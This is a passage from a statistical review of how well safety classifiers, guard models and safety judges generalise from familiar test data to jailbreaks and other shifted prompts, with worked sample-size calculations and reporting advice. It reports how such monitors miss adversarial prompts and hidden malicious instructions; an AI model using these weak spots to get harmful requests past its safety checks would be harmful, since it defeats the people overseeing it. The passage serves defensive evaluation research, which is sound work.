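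The Spearman correlation also rises from 0.10 to about 0.57 across the nine guard models, though it stays at 0.26 across the six developers. For the nine models, the p-value is about 0.12 and the interval runs from −0.22 to 0.91. So the mix of prompts partly explains the low correlation in accuracy, but nine guard models are still too few to show that the relation is positive.

Thresholds also complicate the comparison, because any guard model would catch more harmful prompts if it flagged more readily. LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught the most new harmful prompts, but they also failed to pass more than a third of the harmless ones. A rough correction is to subtract the share of harmless prompts a model failed to pass from the share of harmful prompts it caught.

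On that measure, the top three models on public prompts are also the top three on new ones, with Qwen3Guard just ahead of ShieldGemma-9B for third place. The Spearman correlation is about 0.68, but each model's false alarm rate enters both of its scores, which pushes the correlation up. Testing every guard model at the same false alarm rate, as Feng and colleagues did, would be much better.

Some guard model outputs may not have contained a verdict. Young reports that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B let through 12.5% of harmful prompts and labelled 49.9% correctly. The scoring program presumably couldn't parse a verdict for most of the remaining 38%. In about 11% of cases, the model answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Its accuracy fell by 6.5 points, the least of the nine models, which Young treats as a sign of robustness. If unreadable outputs lowered its score on both prompt sets, the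 small fall is weak evidence of robustness.

### Whether contamination explains the fall

Young suggests that some guard models may have scored well on public prompts because those prompts were in their training data. Such benchmark contamination could change the models' ranking as well as their scores, because developers don't all train on the same public datasets. Young also says that the results can't prove contamination happened.

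Safety classifiers are sometimes tested on texts that were in their training data. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, checked six public benchmarks against the training data of a Polish safety classifier. The training data contained 899 of the 900 texts in one benchmark, PL-Guard. The classifier's F1 for detecting unsafe text on that benchmark was 0.997, which they attribute to memorisation. Its F1 was between 0.56 and 0.67 on the four benchmarks they kept, after they removed any texts that matched the training data.

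But large falls don't require contamination. Fomin's probes had inflated scores in cross-validation even though their test prompts were absent from the training folds.

The prompts in Young's study also differ in difficulty. The ten guard models' average error rate was between 9% and 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, which consists mostly of direct requests for harmful things. It was 55% and 57% on two other public collections, and between 77% and 97% on five categories of new prompts. The high error rates on the two other public collections suggest that being public isn't enough to make prompts easy.

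Young wrote the new prompts partly to defeat guard models, and acknowledges that this may have favoured styles expected to succeed. Some of the prompts are also ambiguous. One asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guard model could reasonably allow it.

Qwen3Guard's score probably fell because the prompts were harder and the model had overfitted to familiar styles, and contamination may also have contributed. Testing on new prompts in the same style as the public ones would help separate these causes. If a guard model did well on them, memorisation probably wouldn't explain its public score.

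### A reversal within one classifier line

Górski and colleagues provide the most direct example of a reversal in a safety classifier. Their classifier, Baszta, labels Polish text in five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They trained a standard version and two variants with one change each. The first variant gave more weight to rare categories during training, and the second averaged the model's representation over all the words instead of using a single summary token.

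The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. The OOD test, Gadzi Język, consists of 520 adversarial Polish prompts.

| Version | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.9111 | 0.699 |
| More weight on rare categories | 0.9136 | 0.656 |
| Average over all words | 0.9138 | 0.606 |

The OOD ranking is the reverse of the ID ranking, so someone who chose the version with the best ID score would have picked the worst one for this shift. Górski and colleagues conclude that developers must select for robustness directly.

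The advice is sensible, but three versions are too few to establish a negative relation. An exact reversal happens by chance one time in six. The ID scores differ by at most 0.0027, so the ID order could easily change with another training run. The 95% interval for the standard version's OOD score runs from 0.493 to 0.797, largely because Gadzi Język contains only 4 vulgar prompts and 18 sexual ones. This interval overstates the uncertainty about the differences between versions, since all three classified the same prompts, but differences in macro F1 still depend heavily on a few examples.

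How Górski and colleagues chose the standard version also makes a reversal more likely. They selected it from many candidates partly because it did well on Gadzi Język. Some of that success was probably luck, so a variant would tend to score lower on the same prompts even if the change made no real difference. On the four other benchmarks, the variant with more weight on rare categories scored lower than the standard version on three and higher on one. Górski and colleagues consider the differences between their versions on these benchmarks to be within noise.

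The same work contains an example of a positive relation between ID and OOD performance when the classifiers differ more. Górski and colleagues also trained two simple classifiers that only count words and strings of characters. All three classifiers in this comparison used thresholds set on ID data.

| Classifier | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes on word counts | 0.717 | 0.393 |
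| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.868 | 0.462 |
| Baszta, standard version | 0.911 | 0.496 |

Here the order is the same on both tests, which would happen by chance one time in six. The two tables are compatible, because these ID scores span about 0.2, while those of the three Baszta versions span only 0.003.

The same standard version has an OOD score of 0.496 in one table and about 0.70 in the other. For the higher score, Górski and colleagues fitted thresholds and a rescaling of the model's probabilities on part of Gadzi Język, where 97% of prompts are about crime and almost none are safe. With these settings, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime. The choice of settings changed the OOD score by about 0.20, more than twice the gap between the best and worst versions.

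Gadzi Język also resembles the training data more than its OOD label implies. None of its prompts appear word for word in the training data, but Górski and colleagues noticed the test's commanding style and so added synthetic training prompts in that style.

### When the OOD tests disagree

A study with one OOD test can't show whether its ranking of classifiers would hold on another. Górski and colleagues compared Baszta with three other classifiers on four Polish benchmarks. Sójka is an earlier Polish classifier with the same five categories, and HerBERT-PL-Guard is another small Polish model. The scores are F1 for deciding between safe and unsafe.

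| Classifier | Cyberbullying (KLEJ CBD) | Moderated posts (BAN-PL) | Harmful prompts (PolyGuard-PL) | Hate speech (HateCheck-PL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baszta | 0.669 | 0.667 | 0.562 | 0.710 |
| Sójka | 0.433 | 0.754 | 0.475 | 0.784 |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 0.459 | 0.762 | 0.816 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | 0.262 | 0.263 | 0.766 | 0.636 |

The four classifiers rank in the same order on moderated posts and hate speech, so the Spearman correlation between those tests is 1. The correlation between cyberbullying and harmful prompts is 0, so an ID score that perfectly predicted the ranking on cyberbullying would be no use for predicting the ranking on harmful prompts. Four classifiers are far too few to estimate these correlations for other models, but their scores show that a set of classifiers may not have a single OOD ranking.

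Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. The BAN-PL benchmark labels posts by whether moderators removed them, and the posts they left up contain plenty of profanity. Baszta flagged 85.5% of those posts. In the table, Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label counts as safe. Counting it as unsafe would raise Qwen3Guard's F1 on moderated posts from 0.263 to 0.623, but would also raise its false alarm rate from 7.8% to 46.8%.

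Fomin also found that the ranking of two detectors from Meta depended on the test. LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests and 28.9% of jailbreaks, while PromptGuard 2 caught 36.7% and 48.5%. Choosing by scores on plainly harmful requests would favor LlamaGuard, the worse choice for a system that mainly faces jailbreaks.

### Judges of harmful responses

Safety judges also face distribution shift, because developers usually check them against human ratings of ordinary model responses, but researchers then use them to grade responses to jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on such responses: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier. The responses came from four language models prompted in five ways, and humans labelled 6,642 of them.

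On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance, although earlier validation studies had reported high agreement with humans. This is evidence that the judges perform far worse on difficult material.

However, the figure doesn't apply to all responses to jailbreaks. To save effort, the researchers asked humans to label only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The data therefore includes only harmless responses that StrongREJECT had misclassified, and leaves out the many obvious refusals.

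For example, suppose a judge gets 55% of such disputed responses right and 99% of the rest. If one response in ten is disputed, the judge's overall accuracy is 94.6%. A judge could therefore score near chance in this study and still be highly accurate elsewhere, even without any distribution shift.

Part of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of "harmful". The human labellers counted partial compliance as harmful and ignored whether the information in a response was correct. A judge trained to detect usable instructions would label some responses differently, even if it applied its own definition correctly.

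The results don't establish whether a judge with higher in-distribution accuracy also has higher out-of-distribution accuracy. Four judges are too few for a significant result on a two-sided rank test, and at least two of them have a Llama base model.

Judges' errors still matter because they can change the ranking of what is being graded. A method that tries many responses gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 independent harmless responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false alarms by multiplying an attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that humans also consider harmful. Two attacks with reported rates of 80% and 60%, and precisions of 0.4 and 0.7, would have corrected rates of 32% and 42%, which reverses their order.

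A judge's prompt can affect its results as much as the choice of judge. Fomin gave one language model, Llama-3.1-8B, four prompts for judging whether a text contained a hidden malicious instruction. The share of these texts it caught ranged from 11% with one prompt to 93% with another, and its false alarm rate rose from 1.4% to 18.9% between the same two prompts. If a study gives each judge a single prompt, some of the apparent difference between judges may come from the prompts.

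### Claims about size and stability

Several of these studies also draw conclusions about what makes a classifier robust, often from even fewer independent comparisons. Young reports that larger guard models did worse within two families. Overall accuracy fell from 62.4% for ShieldGemma-2B to 54.7% for ShieldGemma-9B, and from 59.9% for LlamaGuard-3-1B to 48.4% for LlamaGuard-3-8B. But two pairs would show the same direction of difference half the time by chance. In IBM's pair, the larger model did much better (81.0% against 55.5%), although it was also a newer version.

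The threshold could explain much of the difference in accuracy between the LlamaGuard models. The smaller model flagged far more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, and 65% of the prompts were harmful, so flagging more readily raised its accuracy.

A study with more guard models could still fail to show whether size is related to accuracy. If 14 independent guard models showed a correlation of exactly zero between the two, the Fisher interval would run from −0.53 to 0.53. That would rule out a very strong correlation, but not a moderate one in either direction.

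Young also tested five guard models with seven prompt templates and concluded that the more accurate models were less sensitive to the template. The Spearman correlation between overall accuracy and its range across templates is −0.6 (exact two-sided p = 0.35). Young suggests that stability across templates might be a proxy for generalisation. The correlation between the range and accuracy on new prompts is −0.5 (p = 0.45). Both ideas are plausible, but five models are very weak evidence for them.

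In Fomin's main comparison, AUC on datasets held out of training rises with the size of the language model, from 0.829 at 2 billion parameters to 0.920 at 27 billion, with a Spearman correlation of 1. Fomin also ran part of the experiment on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 0.910, slightly below the 8-billion-parameter one. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.7 (p = 0.23).

A trend with size can also depend on the training data. When Feng and colleagues trained guard models on their standard data, recall on scheming rose with size in the Gemma family, from 14.4% to 37.1% to 42.0%. When they added the other six kinds of failure to the training data, recall on scheming was 70.2%, 81.6% and 76.3%, so the largest model was no longer the best.

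In the Qwen family, the new recalls were 81.8%, 77.4% and 69.2% from the smallest model to the largest, so recall now fell with size. The smallest Qwen guard model, which had the lowest ID recall of the six in the original experiment, now had the highest recall on scheming. A study that used only the Gemma models and the standard training data would have found a consistent trend with size, but no evidence of how easily that trend could disappear.

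## How many model families and shifts each kind of claim needs

If ID and OOD performance are very strongly related, a handful of model families can show that the relation is positive. Two carefully measured models can refute the claim that the model with the better ID score always does better OOD. Showing that there is no relation takes far more families than most studies have.

Below, n is the number of independent families, or the effective sample size if a study tests several related models per family. Most of the calculations use Fisher's z scale, where the standard error is 1/√(n − 3), so they are rough when n is very small.

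### Showing that the relation is positive

A study's power is its chance of getting a significant result if the relation really has a given strength. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For a significant positive result, the observed z has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. It also varies by chance, and 80% of the time it is no more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value. The true value, atanh ρ, therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors above zero, which gives

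n = (2.80 / atanh ρ)² + 3.

The table shows the results alongside figures for 90% power from MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required for tests*.

| True correlation | Families for 80% power | 90% power, Pearson (MRC CBU) | 90% power, Spearman (MRC CBU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 113 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 38 | 46 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 17 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 7 | under 10 | 11 |

A study that uses ranks needs roughly 15 to 25% more families. MRC CBU also quotes a quick rule that a sample size of 8/r² gives at least 80% power with Pearson's correlation. For a correlation of 0.5, that is 32 families, close to the 29 in the table.

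With five families, the power is about 55% if the true correlation is 0.9, 23% if it is 0.7 and 12% if it is 0.5. Low power also makes the significant results misleading. A Pearson correlation from five families has to reach 0.88 to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.5, every significant positive result overstates it by at least 0.38. If journals selected small studies for significance, the published correlations would therefore be high even with a moderate true correlation.

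In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) recommend using at least ten models to check whether two benchmarks rank language models in the same order, which is a related problem. They analyzed dozens of benchmarks and over 200 models, and found that the standard deviation of Kendall's correlation approached 0.25 when they used only a few models at a time. The correlation between two popular chatbot benchmarks, LMSys Arena and MT-Bench, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models they included.

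Ten models is a sensible minimum, but it gives 80% power only if the models are independent and the true correlation is about 0.8 or more. Some published correlations use fewer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes Spearman correlations between 15 benchmarks and requires only five shared models per pair. That's fine for exploring the data, but five models can give a significant result on an exact two-sided rank test only if the two benchmarks rank them in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order.

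### Showing that the relation is strong

To show that a correlation is above 0.7, a study has to distinguish it from 0.7 instead of from zero. If the true correlation is 0.9, the two values are 1.472 − 0.867 = 0.605 apart on the z scale, and the same formula gives (2.80/0.605)² + 3, or about 25 families.

The number of families needed depends heavily on the true correlation. It is 150 if the correlation is 0.8, 12 if it is 0.95, and 6 if it is 0.99. Researchers who expect a nearly perfect linear relationship can therefore reasonably plan small studies, but those studies will be far too small if they are wrong.

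Kelley, Bilson Darku and Chattopadhyay (2019), in *Sequential Accuracy in Parameter Estimation for Population Correlation Coefficients*, describe this as a general problem with planning sample sizes, because the researcher has to assume the number the study is meant to estimate. They propose collecting data in stages and stopping once the confidence interval is narrow enough. This could suit research on safety classifiers, because developers keep releasing new model families.

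The rule for when to stop adding model families has to use the width of the interval. A researcher who keeps adding families until the p-value drops below 0.05 will too often find relations that don't exist. The proofs behind the method rely on large samples, so it doesn't make an interval from five or six families trustworthy.

Bonett and Wright also plan sample size around the width of the confidence interval instead of significance. By Fisher's approximation, a 95% interval with a total width of 0.2 requires about 20 families if the observed correlation is 0.9, 105 if it is 0.7 and 220 if it is 0.5.

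### Showing that there is no relation

To show that ID and OOD scores are unrelated, researchers use equivalence testing. They choose the largest correlation they would consider negligible, then test whether the data rule out a larger correlation, positive or negative.

*Equivalence Tests*, a primer on the method, describes a version with two one-sided tests. With bounds of ±0.3, the researcher uses one test to try to reject correlations of −0.3 or lower and the other to try to reject correlations of 0.3 or higher. The researcher can claim the relation is negligible only if both tests reject their ranges. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3. The primer lists 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 as benchmarks for small, medium and large correlations, which can help in choosing the bounds.

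Even if the observed correlation is exactly zero, the interval fits inside these bounds only when 1.645/√(n − 3) is below atanh(0.3), or 0.310, which takes at least 32 families. A realistic study needs more, because the observed correlation is unlikely to be exactly zero. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* (Shieh, 2021) gives 93 observations for 80% power if the true correlation is zero, 145 if it is 0.1, and 546 if it is 0.2. The number rises because the true correlation is closer to the bound.

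Wider bounds require fewer families. With bounds of ±0.5, a researcher needs at least 12 families to call the correlation negligible, even if the observed correlation is zero, and 32 families for 80% power if the true correlation is zero. But these bounds count a correlation of 0.45 as negligible, which is hard to defend when people use ID scores to choose a classifier.

Shieh criticises the two one-sided tests because in small samples they can never show that a correlation is negligible, and proposes a test that can. The new test has the correct false positive rate, but it doesn't help much with few families. With five families and bounds of ±0.3, the relation would count as negligible if r were within about 0.05 of zero. That would happen 5.5% of the time if the true correlation were zero and 5% of the time if it were 0.3, so the result would be hardly any evidence that the relation is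 negligible.

### Refuting the claim that the better ID model always wins

A universal claim is much easier to refute, because one counterexample is enough. In the invented dataset, family C is more accurate than family B in distribution (90% against 87%) but less accurate out of distribution (64% against 66%). If those accuracies were exact, this pair would refute the claim that the model with the better ID score always does better on shifted data.

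The accuracies are not exact, so the number of test questions matters more here than the number of families. The usual formula for comparing two accuracies p₁ and p₂ with 80% power is

questions = 2.80² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

This gives about 1,800 ID questions and 8,900 OOD questions for B and C. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* gives similar figures of 686 questions to distinguish 85% from 90% and 9,806 to distinguish 50% from 52%. If both classifiers answer the same questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, half as many questions are enough, because part of the noise cancels.

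A small test set can still rank two very different models correctly. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) compared small subsets of benchmarks with the full versions, using hundreds of language models. The subsets and full benchmarks agreed more often on which of two models was better when the models' performance differed more. Researchers who want a convincing counterexample should therefore look for a large reversal, not a two-point one like that between B and C.

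Test questions also have to differ from each other. Miller and colleagues simulated test sets of 10,000 images by altering a few original images many times. This weakened the linear fit much more than doing the same to the training images. A safety test with thousands of jailbreaks built from a dozen templates may similarly contain much less information than its size implies.

A single model family can provide a counterexample to the claim that in-distribution performance always predicts out-of-distribution robustness. Teney and colleagues, for example, used tumour classifiers built from one kind of network. But few people defend that claim, since Miller and colleagues themselves report shifts with no linear trend between the two. One counterexample can't settle the more interesting disagreement, which is about how common the exceptions are.

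### Predicting a new family's OOD accuracy

The line through the five invented families predicts an OOD accuracy of 0.70 for a new family with an ID accuracy of 0.91. The uncertainty has two parts, since families scatter around the line and the line itself is uncertain. A 95% prediction interval combines them:

predicted value ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Here s is the typical distance of a family from the line, which is 0.032 when calculated with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For three degrees of freedom, t is 3.18. The other inputs are x = 0.91, the mean ID accuracy x̄ = 0.898, and the sum of squares, 0.00788. The margin is therefore 3.18 × 0.032 × 1.10, or 0.11, and the interval runs from 0.59 to 0.81.

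That interval is wider than the whole range of OOD accuracies in the data, 0.61 to 0.78. Using probits narrows it to 0.60 to 0.78, still slightly wider than that range. So even a correlation of 0.92 gives very little information about the OOD accuracy of one new family.

Knowing the ID score still roughly halves the width of the prediction interval, which would otherwise run from 0.47 to 0.90. If the scatter stayed the same, adding families would shrink the margin from 11 points with five families to about 8 with ten and 7 with twenty. The margin would never go below 6, because more families make the estimate of the line more precise but don't bring individual families closer to it.

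### Choosing between two families

A team choosing a classifier may only need to know which of two families will do better. Suppose that ID and OOD scores across families follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The differences between two randomly chosen families then have the same correlation, and the chance that both differences have the same sign is

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

At ρ = 0.7, the family with the higher ID score in a pair of families also has the higher OOD score about 75% of the time, and less often when the two ID scores are close. The standard deviation in the table is that of ID scores across families.

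| True correlation | Two random families | ID scores half a standard deviation apart | ID scores two standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 54% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 58% | 79% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 64% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 77% | over 99% |

When the correlation is within an equivalence test's bounds of ±0.3, the one with the higher ID score also does better out of distribution in 40% to 60% of random pairs of families.

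Perlitz and colleagues found the same pattern in real benchmarks. Two benchmarks' rankings agreed less for models with neighbouring ranks than for randomly chosen ones, especially when the comparison included few models.

Choosing the wrong one of two similar families often reduces OOD performance only slightly. Picking the family with the best OOD score would give a team some improvement over a random choice. Under the normal model, picking the family with the best ID score gives, on average, a share ρ of that improvement, or 70% at ρ = 0.7. If a team has no OOD data and no reason to expect a reversal, the ID score is a sensible basis for choosing, even if nobody has measured the correlation precisely.

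### Why more shifts don't replace more families

Suppose a study tests the five invented families under ten shifts. It now has 50 OOD scores but still only five ID scores, and a family that does unusually well under one shift will often do well under others. Let c be the correlation between families' OOD scores under any two shifts, and S the number of shifts. For testing whether the average ID–OOD correlation is zero, n families then count as roughly

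n / (c + (1 − c)/S)

independent families. If c is 0.8, testing five families under ten shifts is worth about 6.1 families, and testing them under a hundred shifts is worth 6.2. The extra scores would count in full if c were zero. But ID scores could then predict OOD scores well under no more than one or two of the shifts, because scores that all closely follow the ID scores must also follow each other.

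Estimating how much the ID–OOD correlation varies from shift to shift requires more than two or three shifts. With three, the true standard deviation of the correlations (on the z scale) could be anywhere from half to six times the observed one. That range assumes each correlation is measured exactly, but with five families each has a standard error of 0.71 on the same scale.

The same problem affects claims that reversals are rare. If a study tests k randomly chosen shifts and finds no reversal, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of shifts that cause a reversal is 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

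| Shifts tested without a reversal | Share of all shifts that could still reverse |
|---|---|
| 2 | up to 78% |
| 3 | up to 63% |
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 59 | up to 5% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because researchers don't choose shifts at random. Earlier work mostly used artificially corrupted images to test methods for predicting a model's OOD performance without labels. *ODP-Bench*, which covers 1,444 models and 29 OOD datasets, tests ten such methods. Most do well on corrupted images but generally fail on natural shifts, so the usual choice of datasets had made them look more reliable than they are.

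Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, varied the number of OOD datasets used to fit OOD detectors. Their numbers are for detection, so they don't apply to OOD accuracy. On the same test images, they compared a detector fitted on other images from the test images' dataset with one fitted only on different datasets. The difference in their results shows how much of the first detector's success was specific to the dataset it had already seen.

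For one type of detector, this difference averaged 13.7 AUROC points across 11 ImageNet classifiers when the second detector had seen one other dataset, and 8.3 points when it had seen four. Across six CIFAR-100 architectures, it fell from 25.9 points with one dataset to 16.8 with five. In both cases it was still falling at the largest number of datasets Lee and Kang used, so four or five OOD datasets were not enough to prepare a detector for the next one. The difference also depended heavily on which dataset came next. For a detector that used all of a classifier's internal features, it ranged from 2.8 points on one ImageNet test to 15.1 on another.

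Tests of the same ability can also rank models differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 language models, and seven models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests with reliable scores, the average Spearman correlation was 0.25. The paper also cites Desai and colleagues' analysis of 56 benchmarks, in which safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly.

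Averaging over many tests makes a ranking more stable. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with tables, includes a proof that the rankings from two independent benchmarks agree more as each includes more datasets. The remaining disagreement eventually shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the pair of models hardest to tell apart. But this stabilises only the average ranking of the models tested, and the classifier with the best average can still be a poor choice for the one shift a team faces.

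### Borrowing evidence from other studies

Researchers who can't get more model families can combine their data with earlier evidence by using a Bayesian prior, which expresses what someone believes before seeing the new data. This can work well for small samples. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses prior information to reduce the extra variability in a task with few questions.

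Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, predict how an AI system will do on a new benchmark by starting with a weak prior from public evaluation results and updating it with at most 31 outcomes. In a competition, their error was 24.6% lower than that of always predicting 50%, which is an easy baseline to beat. Their method estimates the accuracy of one system, not a correlation across families, but the same principle of updating a weak prior with a few observations applies.

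For a correlation, putting the prior on z is convenient. The combined estimate is then an average of the prior mean and the observed z, each weighted by one divided by its squared standard deviation. The five invented families have a z of 1.583 with a standard error of 0.707, so their weight is 2. The table shows the combined estimates under two invented priors.

| Prior on z | 95% interval from the prior alone | Combined estimate of the correlation | Combined 95% interval | Probability that the correlation is above 0.7 |
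|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1.2, SD 0.6 | 0.02 to 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.43 to 0.98 | 86% |
| Mean 0, SD 1 | −0.96 to 0.96 | 0.78 | −0.08 to 0.98 | 63% |

The optimistic prior has a weight of 1/0.6², or 2.78, so it counts for more than the five families do. Someone who starts with the optimistic prior will conclude that the relation is clearly positive and probably strong, while someone who starts with the neutral prior can't quite rule out a correlation of zero. They disagree mostly because their priors differ, and five families are too few to settle the disagreement.

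There is a reasonable case that image studies can justify the optimistic prior. Miller and colleagues repeatedly found an R² of 0.99, which corresponds to a z of about 3, so a prior mean of 1.2 already discounts their results heavily. Salaudeen and colleagues found the same pattern in a task close to safety classification, with a correlation of 0.98 on the full set of toxic comments.

However, the best image results come from models that share training data and cover a wide range of ID accuracy, and competing guard models usually do neither. *ODP-Bench* also shows that a pattern found under artificial shifts can fail under natural ones, even when both involve images. Image studies probably justify a weak prior towards a positive relation when the classifiers share training data and the shift is mild, but they don't justify one for deliberate shifts such as jailbreaks.

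A single bell-shaped prior also poorly describes the beliefs of someone who thinks most shifts give a line and a few reverse it. Suppose a fifth of all shifts reverse the relation, with z centred on −1.2 for those shifts and 1.2 for the rest, and an SD of 0.6 for both groups. With the five families' data, the chance that the tested shift reverses the relation falls from 20% to about 0.3%. But the next shift still has a 20% chance of reversing it, so data from one shift can't replace evidence about how common reversals are.

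A team that has unlabelled prompts from the new source can check more directly whether ID and OOD accuracy fall on a line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, which doesn't require labels. If agreement on OOD data is a linear function of agreement on ID data, accuracy usually follows the same line, so the team can estimate its slope and pick the model with the best ID score. The method is promising, but five families make only ten pairs, and those pairs aren't independent. Classifiers with the same base model may also agree because they make the same mistakes. *ODP-Bench* tested this method and nine others, and most of the ten performed poorly on natural shifts.

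### When the existing families are the whole population

Someone could object that these calculations treat the tested families as a sample, when only a limited number of organisations build safety classifiers. The 18 guard models in *TRACE*, for example, came from nine series. If a study tests every existing family, it is a census and has no sampling error. The correlation of 0.92 would then be the correct value for that test, apart from measurement noise.

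This is a good argument for claims about existing models, and it helps a little even when the census is incomplete. If only 12 families existed and a study tested five at random, the usual correction for a small population would raise the lower end of the Fisher interval from 0.19 to somewhere between 0.4 and 0.5.

But a census makes the correlation much less useful, because a team with OOD scores for every existing family can pick the highest-scoring one and ignore the ID scores. The team needs the correlation only for untested families or shifts, which the census doesn't cover.

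Future families may also differ from existing ones in ways that change the relation. Krumpl and colleagues argue that earlier studies of OOD detection missed its complicated relation to ID accuracy partly because they often didn't include models trained in diverse ways. Even a survey of every model available to those studies could have given the wrong impression of later models. The same could happen with safety classifiers if developers start to train them on jailbreaks that an automated attacker keeps updating.

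For claims about future models, it is better to treat the existing families as a sample and say that the sample isn't random. The confidence interval then describes only part of the uncertainty, probably the smaller part if training methods are changing quickly.

### What a small study should report

A small study can still be useful if readers can see how little data it has. For the five invented families, a good summary would give all of the following:

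- The study tested five independent families under one shift, and r was 0.92, with a 95% Fisher interval from 0.19 to 0.99.
- The exact two-sided p-value for the rank correlation was 0.083, and the smallest possible value with five families is 0.017.
- Leaving out one family at a time gave correlations from 0.86 to 0.99.
- For a new family with an ID accuracy of 91%, the 95% prediction interval for OOD accuracy was 59% to 81%.

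Lee and Kang illustrate the second item. Their result had the same direction in all six CIFAR-100 architectures, which gave a p-value of 0.031. They point out that this is the smallest p-value the test can give with six architectures, so it shows that the direction was the same in all six but not how large the effect was. They also averaged three training runs for each architecture instead of counting each run separately.

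A study that claims a relation is weak should show that noise isn't the reason. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* does this by correcting each correlation with the lowest plausible reliabilities, which gives the largest correction. If the corrected correlation is still low, measurement noise probably doesn't explain it. For noise from prompts, Li and Ni advise testing every model with the same set of prompt configurations and comparing models within each configuration.

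*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a statistics package that emphasises intervals and effect sizes over p-values. It also favours intervals for the difference between two models, because noise that affects both models cancels. This suits a team choosing between two models. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 data points. If each model family counted as one data point, that rule would exclude most studies of safety classifiers. A wide interval is still better than none, because later studies can combine it with their own data.

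Before they see the results, researchers should decide how to group the models, which test to use and what counts as a negligible relation. They should also publish every model's ID and OOD scores under every shift, with the number of test questions and each model's base model and developer. Others can then group the models differently, add new families and recalculate the correlation.
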